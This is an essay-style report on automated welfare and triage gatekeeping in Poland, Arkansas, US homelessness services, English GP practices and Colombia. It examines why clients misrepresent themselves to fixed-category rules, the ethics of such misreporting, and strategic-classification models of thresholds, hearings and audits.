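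The boundaries between profiles also depended on money. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from ministry documents that officials adjusted the formula to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15, and expected this to move more than a tenth of unemployed people to a different profile. People could therefore change profile even if nothing in their lives had changed. The formula did not produce the intended split. According to the court, in the first two years about 70 per cent of people were in profile II, about 30 per cent in profile III and very few in profile I.

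In Poland, ministry officials and job-office staff wrote the questions and the initial scores, mostly before the law was drafted. A statistician joined later, mainly to make the formula match the chosen proportions. The ministry used the software to take discretion from local job offices over which it had little direct authority, whereas in the Dutch pattern discretion passed to software developers.

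### What Polish staff and clients did

Counsellors could change the computer's result. In the early data, they changed only 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors made at least one change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put the figure for the scheme as a whole below 4 per cent of profiles. A counsellor who changed a profile had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, so the low rate doesn't show that the profiles were nearly always right.

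Counsellors could also influence the result less openly, by choosing which answers to tick. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe three ways counsellors dealt with homelessness. Some ticked the nearest listed answer, such as "too much competition" for a person whom employers rejected for having no address. Others looked for a listed problem, such as poor health, that might be connected with being homeless. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

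Clients also gave conditional answers. They might agree to commute three hours a day or move abroad if the pay was high enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to do it. Counsellors had little time to decide, since interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014 and most took no more than four in 2015. Some counsellors skipped questions because they thought they knew the answers.

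The ministry had told counsellors to hide the list of answers because it feared that people would learn which ones to give. Clients spoke freely and could not see or correct what the counsellor ticked. One man learned from a researcher that there were three profiles and did not know which was his. Other clients could have studied the questions after a news site published the leaked questionnaire in 2014. Some asked in writing for a different profile, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to what the client expected. Researchers describe counsellors reshaping answers in much more detail than they describe clients doing so. Poland therefore provides good evidence that the categories fitted badly, but much weaker evidence that the poor fit led clients to lie.

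A constitutional ruling ended the scheme. In June 2018 the court ruled unanimously that parliament should not have left the profiling method to a ministerial regulation, because the constitution requires a statute to govern the collection of personal data. It accepted the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. In a notice issued the same day, Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018) pointed out that the law left unclear whether staff could correct the computer's result and whether a client could request a new profile.

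Parliament could have put the same questions into a statute, but the government chose to abolish profiling in June 2019. Its justification, available on the website of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, cites a survey of 327 job offices. Of these, 44.6 per cent said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 54.1 per cent found the system too inflexible. Auditors had also found that clients at most of the offices they inspected misunderstood some questions, which could have put people in the wrong profile.

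### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas algorithm that De Liban challenged in court set how many hours of home help disabled people received with tasks such as washing and dressing. Nurses had previously set the hours, Associated Press (2018) reported. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes and began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. An assessor recorded a person's condition, the software placed the person in a group, and the group determined the hours.

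People with severe physical disabilities told the court that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. One plaintiff in a related federal case had cerebral palsy and another had Alzheimer's disease.

Colin Lecher described in The Verge in 2018 how the system went wrong for people with particular disabilities. One item asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. That answer was true if the question covered only existing feet, but absurd if a missing foot counted as a problem. The software also miscalculated hours for people with cerebral palsy, mostly giving them too few, and the vendor had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes. The mistakes with cerebral palsy and diabetes were programming errors that could have been fixed without changing the categories.

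The 43 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that the categories fitted people badly. Software could sort people perfectly and still give every group too few hours, and nurses with a smaller budget would also have had to make cuts. The amputee's case is better evidence of a bad fit, although it concerns only one person.

The courts did not decide whether the groups described disability well. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, finding that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win. In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the algorithm and barred its use until the department had properly adopted a rule. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reports that Griffen held the department in contempt a week later for violating the order. State legislators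 reviewed the rule and let it go forward, though the chairman of their panel called the method "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*.

In both Poland and Arkansas, then, opponents of the algorithm won because of how the government had adopted it. An agency can correct a faulty adoption process without changing any of the questions.

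### The case for fixed categories

Griffen's order might have returned the decision to the nurses, but an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (*DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette). The reasonable argument behind this is that people with the same needs should receive the same help whichever nurse they meet. Petersen (2021), in *Discretion and Public Digitalisation*, reports that the Danish government similarly favours "objective criteria over discretion", partly because it expects faster decisions.

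Fixed categories can also be predictable. A carer who knows that the threshold is 35 hours can tell before applying whether she will qualify, and if the number is unfair, she can campaign against it. A standard such as "reasonable need" gives her less to plan around or object to.

In Poland's scheme, the ministry kept the questions and scores secret, which made the result unpredictable for clients. The ministry reported that its software had reduced differences between job offices, but some offices changed clients' profiles fairly often and others almost never. The scheme was fast, partly because it left questions out.

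The arrangement that profiling replaced was also flawed. About 90 per cent of unemployed people belonged to groups with legal priority for help, but fewer than 13 in 100 received any in 2011, so staff had to choose among them on other grounds. Abolishing the profiles ended a bad way of rationing places but did not increase the number of places.

### Text boxes and the categories behind them

Language models could let a client explain the case in ordinary words instead of choosing a fixed category, but whether this helps the carer depends on what happens to her words afterwards. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare in Europe, covers chatbots built on language models, among other systems.

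In one design, the model reads the text and fills in the fields of the old form. Polish counsellors did the same job, matching what clients said in their own words to a closed list. A model could take more time over this than a counsellor with four minutes. It could explain an ambiguous question and ask about bad weeks even if the carer did not mention them. But if the rule still accepts only a number, the model must either enter 30, which leads to the same refusal, or enter 35 and make an exception that nobody authorised.

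A model could instead pass unusual accounts to an official. This would give the carer a hearing if the official had the power to pay her, and the agency would learn that such cases exist. It would work only if the model flagged her case as unusual and the agency had enough officials to handle the referrals.

The third possibility is to let the model apply a standard such as "reasonable need" and decide the case itself. This would remove the fixed category and change Kaplow's calculation. In the earlier example, the rule saved $40 of officials' time on each case and lost $20 through extra mistakes. If software could apply the standard so cheaply that the rule saved only $15 per case, the rule would never pay for itself. This assumes the model would decide as well as the officials. The small models that Pokharel and colleagues tested often changed their ranking of homeless households when they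 repeated the task, so an agency would have to check whether a newer model treated similar people alike.

An agency can find out which design it has by submitting two applications that are identical except that one mentions the bad weeks. If that fact can never change the decision or send the case to an official, the system is still using the fixed category, even though the form now has a text box. This could be worse for the carer than the old form, where she could at least see that the question was about hours in an ordinary week. Given only an empty box, she may write a page about her relative's illness and never learn that the decision depended on that number.

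## What counts as misrepresentation, and how clients practise it

A carer who knows that the decision depends on one number can change that number. Whether this is dishonest depends on what she takes the question to mean. Misrepresentation is giving a description meant to make a human gatekeeper believe, or an automated one record and act on, something the client thinks is false. A patient who mistakes indigestion for a heart attack and reports a heart attack has made an error but has not misrepresented anything, because she believes what she reports.

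Philosophers distinguish lying, which is saying something you believe to be false, from misleading, which is saying something true in order to leave a false impression. In a standard example, pursuers of Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, met him on the Nile without recognising him and asked whether Athanasius was close. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not in general morally better than lying, since the speaker sets out to deceive either way, although many people think Athanasius's reply cleverer and more honourable than a lie.

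Misrepresentation includes both lying and misleading with true statements, but forms make it hard to mislead without lying. A carer who gives 50 hours of care in some weeks, but fewer in most, could truthfully tell a clerk about the 50-hour weeks and let the clerk assume that most weeks are like that. Entering 50 in a box labelled "hours in an ordinary week" would be a false answer. With a text box or a chatbot, she could again mislead using only true statements.

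### Six practices

People who complain about clients "gaming the system" usually lump together several practices, some of which are honest.

| Practice | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The client invents a fact | A patient with a cold reports chest pain |
| Exaggeration | The client overstates a real fact | A patient with moderate pain calls it unbearable |
| Omission | The client leaves out a fact that the gate asks for | A claimant does not list cash earnings |
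| Translation | The client restates a true need in words or numbers the form will accept | A carer counts the hours she lies awake listening for her relative |
| Coaching | A helper suggests what to answer | A shelter worker tells a client which score leads to housing |
| False route | The client picks a menu option that does not match their purpose | A customer with a complaint chooses "new policies" to reach a person |

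Fabrication and deliberate exaggeration are misrepresentation. An omission counts only if the client intends the missing answer to be read as a "no". Someone who skips a question about self-harm because they can't face it has not tried to mislead anyone.

Translation is honest as long as the client thinks the new wording is true in the sense the form intends. A lot of it is clerical. The social workers interviewed for *Recordkeeping, logistics, and translation*, a study of services for homeless people, explained forms to clients and put clients' circumstances into terms the forms accepted. They knew that a missing middle initial could leave someone without permanent housing for months.

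When a helper coaches a client, the helper chooses the words, and the answer can be true or false. If the helper knows that it is false and the client doesn't, only the helper is misrepresenting the case. Repeating "agent" to a voice bot deceives nobody, but a caller who chooses "new policies" without wanting to buy one is lying. The lie is usually small and normally lasts only until a member of staff answers and the caller explains.

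### Hard cases

If the carer takes the question at face value, she is lying when she enters 35, because she thinks her ordinary week is 30 hours and wants the software to record something else. Her good claim to the payment may affect whether anyone should blame her, but she is still lying. If her bad weeks bring her average up to 35 and she sincerely reads "ordinary week" as an average, she is translating, even if the agency meant something different. One way to test her sincerity is to ask whether she would still use the average if it meant losing the payment.

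In *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. A harder case is a man who had to rate many feelings from 1 to 10. He said his mind did not work like that and he could not put a number on how he felt. He made the numbers up and gave 10 for everything, because he thought a lower score would disqualify him from support.

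If he thought his sleep was fine and gave it the worst score, he misrepresented his sleep. But he may have had no idea which number was right, in which case he did not believe any particular 10 was false. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described speakers who care only about the effect of their words and not whether they are true. The man's overall message, that he needed help, may also have been accurate. Even so, his answers meet the definition of misrepresentation, because he knew that his numbers did not measure anything and wanted the service to treat them as if they did. A clinician who used the separate ratings to choose a treatment would learn nothing from them.

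Refusing to answer a form's questions is different from misrepresentation. One patient at an English doctor's surgery wrote "I NEED TO SEE SOMEONE" in every field of an online form. She was uncooperative, but her answers could not have misled anyone about her sleep or her medication.

### Words that signal urgency

That patient appears in *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026), a study based on about 600 hours of observation at three general practices in England between 2022 and 2024, and on interviews with staff and patients. Two of the practices put every request into an online system, where a triage doctor read it before anyone booked an appointment. Patients described learning to use phrases such as "severe mental illness" and "complex patient", or the photographs they attached, to signal that they needed an urgent or face-to-face appointment.

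The doctors tried to interpret these signals and were wary of taking shocking language at face value. One read a graphic description of vomiting blood as "testing the boundaries" of whether a doctor would call back. The patient could not write again to insist unless the doctor chose to allow a reply. Some patients avoided the form altogether. An older woman used several phone lines to get through the 8 a.m. queue, which involved no deception.

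Doctors made most of these decisions, so the study is better evidence about one-way written requests than about software that decides. One product in use was closer to an automated gatekeeper. It gave patients a questionnaire, and certain answers could redirect them to an emergency department before practice staff saw the request. A patient who exaggerated to get an appointment with their own doctor might be directed to hospital instead.

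Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 patients and 20 practitioners in and around Bristol in 2023 for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*. One patient said she had to "bend it" to make the form work, and that writing that she was having a hard time seemed to get her an appointment. What she wrote may well have been true, in which case she had found the honest wording that the practice responded to, although it felt to her like a trick.

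Some of the practitioners said that patients exaggerated to be seen sooner. Most described the opposite problem, that patients wrote too little for anyone to judge how much danger they were in. Patients said one reason was that they did not know who would read the form.

Dorata and colleagues also found that some people hid how ill they were. One woman said she had been "lying through my teeth" because she expected an honest answer to get her admitted to hospital. Another participant said people might deny self-harm in a face-to-face assessment to avoid being sent to an emergency department. The argument about automated gatekeepers is mostly about clients who overstate their case to get in. Clients also understate it when they fear how the service will respond to the truth, and a service that marked down high scores to correct for exaggeration would still miss clients who hid their risk.

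### The VI-SPDAT

Research on one American questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), describes both kinds of false answer. Many communities have used it to decide which homeless people should get scarce housing. A worker usually asks the questions, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 17, with higher scores for more vulnerable people. In Los Angeles, people who scored 8 or more used to join a queue, ordered by score, for permanent housing with support, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

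*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reproduces the questions, which cover whether the person sells prescribed painkillers, runs drugs or exchanges sex for money. A homeless person therefore improves their chance of a home by admitting to a crime, often to someone they have just met.

Brown, Fyall and colleagues (2021), in *A Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*, studied the system in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. In 2019 they held interviews and focus groups with 18 tenants housed through the system, 27 front-line staff and 11 policy leaders. One tenant had denied things or skipped the details at his first assessment because he had learned not to share them. Staff thought that undocumented immigrants held back for fear of deportation, and that people who had experienced racism had less reason to trust the assessor. A policy leader pointed out that workers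 in a "clean and sober" shelter were asking residents about their drug use.

Other clients overstated their problems. People on the street told each other which answers counted. Some assessors told clients what score they needed, or assessed the same person repeatedly until the score was high enough. One staff member said of clients, "We've created this system that forces them to lie." One tenant, who had heard that a score of 16 or 17 gave a good chance of housing, admitted that this influenced their answers. Another did not know whether to overstate or understate their problems, because serious problems might look like a reason to help or a sign that the person would be difficult to house.

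The word "forces" is stronger than the evidence supports. Every tenant in the study had already found housing, so the interviews cannot show how truthful applicants fared, and nobody checked the answers against records. The interviews do establish that clients and staff knew the practice well and that helpers took part in it.

Coaching can also make answers more accurate. The USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) reports that 52 per cent of 45 service providers surveyed in Los Angeles said it was a challenge to get clients to trust them with information. In separate interviews with 20 providers and 10 clients, one provider said that an agency wanting to raise a client's "housing score" could talk to the client a week or two beforehand and run through the topics so that they could prepare their answers. Some clients might prepare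 exaggerations, while others who had distrusted the first assessor might finally say what had happened to them. Either would raise the score, and nobody could tell from the score alone which had happened.

False answers and poor questions may both help to explain why the tool performed badly. The USC researchers found that it was little better than a random guess at predicting outcomes such as jail, hospital admission and death. Black and Latino clients tended to score lower than white clients even when they were more likely to come to such harm. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, which used records of 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016, also found weaknesses. A summary by the Homeless Hub (2018) gives three possible causes: the tool itself, the way staff used it, and people's reluctance to disclose sensitive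 facts accurately. The *Scoping review of the characteristics assessed by vulnerability indices* mentions an extreme example of such reluctance, a study in which no participant reported having HIV. The researchers themselves did not believe that result.

In December 2020 OrgCode, the company behind the VI-SPDAT, advised communities to phase it out. King County had removed it by March 2022, and Los Angeles has moved to a revised version whose score now affects eligibility but no longer fixes a person's place in the queue. San Diego was still using the original in January 2025, but the Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) told outreach workers to build rapport and trust before giving it. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) describes a city that avoided the tool from the start. Its workers treated a client's first answers as provisional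 and updated the record as the client told them more. Under this approach, workers expect incomplete answers at a first meeting and do not suspect dishonesty because of them.

### An old practice

Clients were deceiving human officials long before agencies automated their gatekeeping. *Making Ends Meet* (1997), by Kathryn Edin and Laura Lein, reports interviews with 379 low-income single mothers in four American cities, 214 of whom relied on welfare. Benefits covered less than two-thirds of these 214 mothers' average monthly spending. They made up the difference through work, charity, and help from relatives and boyfriends, and about four in ten did paid work they did not report. A mother who declared her wages could soon lose almost as much in benefits as she earned.

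These mothers could talk to their caseworkers, but talking would not have helped. A caseworker who learned about the cleaning job was supposed to cut the grant and had no power to make an exception, however well the mother explained why she needed the money. Edin and Lein's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that misrepresentation requires automation. They fit a narrower claim, that people hide facts from any gatekeeper, human or automated, that will use those facts against them and cannot take the rest of their situation into account.

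John Gilliom's *Overseers of the Poor* (2001) describes the same conflict in a computerised system. It draws on interviews with about 50 mothers on welfare in Appalachian Ohio, where a statewide computer system checked what they reported against other records. The mothers feared and resented the system, but many evaded it anyway, typically through small cash jobs and help from family that left no records for the computer to match. They mostly justified this by their children's needs and said much less about a right to privacy.

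Ohio's computers evidently did not end concealment. They may have shifted it towards income that left no record, but Gilliom had no comparable interviews from before the system arrived to test this. Mothers in Ohio also still dealt with caseworkers, so the study shows how people behave when a computer checks on them, but not how they behave when it replaces the caseworker.

Clients can deceive even a gatekeeper who examines them in person. For *Non-urgent patients in emergency centres in Western Cape district health services*, Pather, Mash and van Hoving (2025) interviewed 20 senior doctors in South Africa, where nurses sort emergency patients face to face. The doctors said that some patients had learned to complain of collapse, chest pain or shortness of breath to get a more urgent category. One described patients who arrived slumped in a wheelchair, apparently unable to speak, then got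 up and moved to an ordinary chair once the nurse had finished. Nurses also sometimes misapplied the categories to favour relatives or people they knew. This is the doctors' account, and the patients might have described some of these episodes differently.

Misrepresentation clearly did not begin with automation, but automation could make it more common, or leave clients to adjust entries that caseworkers used to adjust themselves. None of these studies can settle this, because none compares the same gatekeeping process with and without software or measures how often people gave false answers. Experiments on whether people lie more readily to machines address part of the question directly.

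### Whether a gate that will not listen excuses it

The mothers in Gilliom's study thought they had done nothing shameful. Their reasoning, applied to gates in general, can be set out in six premises.

1. The service exists to help people in the client's situation.
2. A true answer will lead to a refusal, because the gate ignores a fact that matters to the service's purpose.
3. Nobody with the power to change the result will hear that fact in time.
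4. The refusal will do the client serious harm.
5. The false answer gets the client only what the service would have given if it had taken the fact into account.
6. Someone who gives a false answer in these conditions does not deserve blame for it.

The conclusion is that the misrepresentation is excusable, which is weaker than saying it is right. In "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, which means saying it was a good thing to do, from excusing it, which means admitting it was bad but denying that the person is fully to blame.

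The carer example is set up so that the first two premises hold, and the fifth holds too if the programme pays everyone the same amount. Real clients have to judge for themselves whether the premises hold, and they benefit from deciding that they do. Most people who want a benefit can persuade themselves that it was meant for them. A homeless person in Seattle knew how badly they needed a home but could not compare their need with that of several thousand strangers.

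The third premise is often false, or true only for some clients. At one of the English practices, a man whom the system had given a telephone appointment went to the front desk and argued for one in person. A receptionist went to ask, and the doctor saw him shortly afterwards. A patient who could have done the same has little excuse for inventing symptoms online, though someone who is housebound or cannot argue in English has more.

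The sixth premise draws the most serious objections, because it covers only the client and the gate. When places are limited, a false answer moves the client ahead of somebody else, who may be just as needy and may have told the truth. One tenant whom Brown and colleagues interviewed felt guilty about taking a home that another person could have had, while recognising that they needed it to survive. In the South African emergency centres, patients who invent chest pain compete for care with patients who have it. At one hospital, very urgent patients were supposed to see a doctor within ten minutes but waited two to four hours on average.

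A defender of exaggeration can reply that the queue was already in the wrong order. Pather and colleagues heard many stories of patients who died after nurses had classed them as non-urgent, including one of a young person with stomach cramps who gave up waiting and was dead on arrival when brought back the same day. A truthful patient also ends up too far back if other people exaggerate. This is a fair defence of exaggerating just enough to reach one's proper place, but patients don't know what that place is, and those who guess will tend to guess high.

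False answers also make true ones less believable. Suppose that 20 patients a month truthfully tell a practice that they are in severe pain and 5 others say so falsely. A doctor who believes all of them will be right 80 per cent of the time. If false reports rise to 60, the doctor will be right only 25 per cent of the time and will sensibly start to discount such reports. The 20 patients in severe pain can then no longer rely on simply saying so. The doctor who doubted the report of vomiting blood may have been right, but another patient who writes the same words could be bleeding.

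Each person who exaggerates can correctly say that one more false report made no noticeable difference. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok proposed judging a lie instead by whether the liar could defend it openly to reasonable people, including those it affects. The carer could make a good case to the people who designed her programme, but they could hardly announce that carers may enter 35 whenever they feel they deserve the payment, because the threshold would then mean nothing.

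The organisation shares the blame if it has made honest explanation impossible. If a practice let patients reply, it could ask the patient who reported vomiting blood how much and when, and guess less. That is a reason to change the system, but it doesn't help a patient whom a doctor disbelieves now because of what other people wrote earlier.

The argument holds up best if we add the condition that nobody with an equal or greater need loses out. The carer can probably meet this condition, because her programme pays everyone who qualifies and she takes no one else's place by answering 35. A patient who invents chest pain usually cannot meet it, unless they have good reason to think they are as ill as the people they are overtaking.

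## Why a fixed rule rewards misreporting

Simple arithmetic can show how strong an incentive the carer's form gives her to write 35. Computer scientists study such incentives as strategic classification, which means sorting people who can alter the facts used to sort them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model as a game with two moves. An organisation publishes its rule, and each person then decides whether to change their own data before the organisation applies the rule. People change their data only when the value of acceptance to them outweighs the burden of making the change.

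In Hardt and colleagues' opening example, a school notices that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If it admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Those parents would break no rule, and Hardt and colleagues define gaming as conduct that is not dishonest. But their model also fits false answers if it treats the risk of getting caught and the discomfort of lying like the price of the books.

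### The carer's gain

Suppose that a programme pays a benefit worth B to anyone who reports at least t hours of care, and that each overstated hour costs the client c in effort, risk and conscience. Someone whose true figure is x, which is below t, gains by overstating when

c(t − x) < B.

For the carer, t is 35 and x is 30. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to her and each false hour she reports takes 10 off that value. Overstating by five hours leaves her with a net gain of 50, while the honest answer leaves her with nothing. Anyone who gives more than 25 but fewer than 35 hours of care gains by overstating. At exactly 25, the ten false hours would cancel the full value of the payment.

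This calculation does not include the bad weeks. A carer with a steady 30 hours, who could manage a job, also gains 50 by writing 35. People therefore gain equally from a false answer whether the rule would rightly or wrongly refuse them. A clerk who could only compare the number with 35 would create the same incentive.

Conscience might lead only one of the two carers to lie. If the carer with bad weeks feels entitled to the payment, a false hour might cost her only 8, while it costs the steady carer 25. Overstating would then gain her 60 and lose the steady carer 25, so only the carer with bad weeks would do it, and the programme would make better decisions because of her lie. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, also note that manipulation can make a rule more accurate if the people who manipulate are the ones it should admit. It is just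 as possible that a scrupulous carer with a good claim stays out while a steady carer with fewer scruples gets in.

### Raising the threshold

An agency that expects people to overstate by up to ten hours can raise the threshold to 45. Carers who give more than 35 hours can still gain by claiming 45, but those who give less cannot. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a broad class of cost functions, which describe how hard each manipulation is for people, an organisation that knows the function can find a rule that is almost as accurate as any rule could be once people respond to it.

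The higher threshold restores the intended group only if carers between 35 and 45 hours overstate too. Suppose that 100 carers give between 25 and 35 hours, another 100 give between 35 and 45, and 30 in each group never lie. With the threshold at 35, the programme pays 70 people who do not meet its standard. Raising it to 45 excludes those 70, but also 30 honest carers who do meet the standard. The other 70 carers in the higher group overstate their hours and keep the payment. The carer with 30 hours and bad weeks would now have to overstate by 15 hours, at a cost of 150, so she gives up.

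In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden and define it as the minimum a qualified person must spend to get the rule to accept them, averaged over all qualified people. They prove that whenever an organisation improves its accuracy by guarding against gaming, the social burden rises. If the organisation keeps raising its threshold, its accuracy eventually starts to fall, but the burden never falls. They therefore suggest that organisations often do best with a threshold between ignoring gaming and guarding against it as fully as possible. After a natural disaster, for instance, an aid organisation cannot afford to pay many false claims, but the people it exists to help are the least able to meet a higher threshold.

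The burden also falls unequally. If every change costs one group twice as much as another, that group's burden is twice as large, and the gap widens each time the threshold rises. A gap can appear even when costs are equal, if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the cutoff increased the burden on Black borrowers more. The researchers assumed rather than measured the cost of raising a score by one point, so their example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

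*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines an organisation that knows each group's costs but has to apply one rule to everybody. Suppose that a false hour costs half the carers 10 and the other half 20, perhaps because the second half have nobody to advise them or more to fear from an investigation. The low-cost half will overstate by up to ten hours and the high-cost half by up to five. To admit exactly those who give 35 hours or more, the agency would need a threshold of 45 for the low-cost half and 40 for the high-cost half.

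If the threshold is 42, carers who can easily inflate their hours get in with 32 true hours, while those who find it harder need 37. Hu and colleagues prove that the best single threshold always lies between the ones that would be right for each group, here 40 and 45. Any wrongful admissions are then in the group that can inflate more easily, and any wrongful refusals are in the other. A threshold of 45 prevents wrongful admissions but allows the most wrongful refusals of any threshold in the range, and a threshold of 40 does the reverse.

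Helping the disadvantaged group can make matters worse. Suppose the agency cares most about wrongful refusals and sets the threshold at 40 hours. Someone then subsidises the high-cost carers, so that a false hour costs them 10, the same as it costs low-cost carers. The agency can now raise the threshold to 45 and sort everybody correctly. But a high-cost carer with 38 true hours, who used to spend 40 on overstating by two hours, now spends 70 on overstating by seven. Low-cost carers also spend more on overstating or lose the payment, so only the agency gains. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and find that in many of them everyone, including the organisation, would have preferred manipulation to be impossible.

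A fixed threshold would not be fair to individuals either, even if misreporting were equally hard for everyone. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold always treats some similar people differently once they respond to it. With the threshold at 35 hours, a carer who provides 26 hours of care can gain by overstating them to claim the payment, but one who provides 24 cannot, although their lives may be almost the same.

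### Adding a hearing

So far honesty has earned the carer nothing. Suppose instead that a client who gives the true figure can ask for a hearing, which succeeds with probability p and costs k in time, paperwork and worry. Honesty is then the better choice when

pB − k > B − c(t − x).

The right-hand side is still 50 for the carer, so everything depends on how good the hearing is.

| The carer's choice | Calculation | Expected gain |
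|---|---|---|
| Writes 30, no hearing | nothing | 0 |
| Writes 35 | 100 − (10 × 5) | 50 |
| Writes 30, good hearing (p = 0.8, k = 10) | (0.8 × 100) − 10 | 70 |
| Writes 30, poor hearing (p = 0.5, k = 20) | (0.5 × 100) − 20 | 30 |

She does better by telling the truth if the hearing is good, but not if it is poor, even though the poor hearing would find in her favour half the time. If a hearing costs her 20, it would have to succeed more than 70 per cent of the time for telling the truth to be the better choice. An agency can therefore offer a hearing and still leave people better off misreporting to avoid it.

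A hearing does little to deter the steady carer from writing 35, because she will probably lose if it works properly. With a one-in-ten chance of success and a cost of 10, the hearing is worth nothing to her, and she still gains 50 by writing 35. But with a hearing available, people with good claims no longer need to lie, so an agency could check answers more strictly without shutting them out.

The table also treats the two routes as alternatives, so the carer can take only one. If she could try the poor hearing first and write 35 if it failed, her expected gain would be 55, slightly more than from lying at once. But the hearing would leave a record of her 30 hours, which would make writing 35 much riskier.

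Researchers extended the model in 2025 and 2026, but they paid far more attention to audits than to hearings. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to a hearing. It models a series of automated decisions with rising difficulty and reward, in which each classifier can decline to decide when its confidence is low. Some designs encourage genuine effort even when gaming is easier. Declining to decide would help the carer only if somebody then asked her about the bad weeks. A rule that compares 30 with 35 would never decline, because the result is always certain.

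### Adding audits

Audits reduce the expected payoff from lying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an organisation that chooses how often to check each fact as well as how much weight to give it. In its example, a loan applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or falsely by inflating a report of their assets, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. If the lender detects 5 per cent of false reports, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential.

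Auditing works less well for the carer. Suppose a false answer, if caught, costs her the payment of 100 and a fine of another 100. The expected loss cancels her gain of 50 once the chance of detection reaches 25 per cent. But unlike the loan applicant, she cannot qualify honestly without giving her relative more care than the relative needs, so when the audit makes her tell the truth, the rule wrongly refuses her.

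But if the agency combines a hearing with audits that have a 15 per cent chance of catching her, overstating is worth only 20 to her, less than the 30 she can expect from even the poor hearing. Without a hearing, she would still do better by lying, despite the same audits. Offering a hearing therefore lets the agency get truthful answers from people like her with fewer audits.

Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing is not always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, overall welfare is highest when checks are just strong enough to deter gaming. Clients respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught, so an organisation can deter them with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. Because checking costs money, an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe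 penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also works out the best audit policies for several objectives. It takes the decision rule as given and leaves open what happens when checks are unreliable or cover only some of the facts. An audit of the carer's hours would be unreliable because only the household sees most of them.

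### Where the assumptions fail

These results depend on clients knowing the rule. According to *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), most of the literature assumes that both sides fully know the rule, which facts people can manipulate and what manipulation costs. Clients often know much less. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models people who cannot see the rule but know what some accepted applicants reported, and copy them. Homeless people in Seattle did something similar when they told each other which answers counted. Copying could spread a successful answer to people in different circumstances, including some who would have qualified by telling the truth.

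Another weakness of the carer's sums is that they assume she minds each false hour equally. People who dislike lying may mind the first false hour much more than the fifth. If telling any lie bothered her as much as losing 120, she would not write 35 for a payment worth 100, whether she was one hour short or ten. How many people are like this, and whether it matters that they are answering a machine, are questions for psychology.

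The basic model also assumes that the threshold would sort people correctly if it were applied to true facts. Under that assumption, every false answer that changes a decision makes decisions less accurate. The assumption fails for the carer with bad weeks and for anyone else whom a fixed category fits badly, so the mathematical results on accuracy apply best to programmes whose categories already fit people well.

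Finally, in the model, clients supply their own data. In many programmes, an official writes it down and may have their own reasons to change it.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia shows what can happen when those officials learn the formula. From 1994 to 2003, its municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*.

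The government explained the formula to municipal administrators some time after July 1997. From 1998 on, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over time. Separate household surveys, which did not affect anyone's benefits, showed no such difference.

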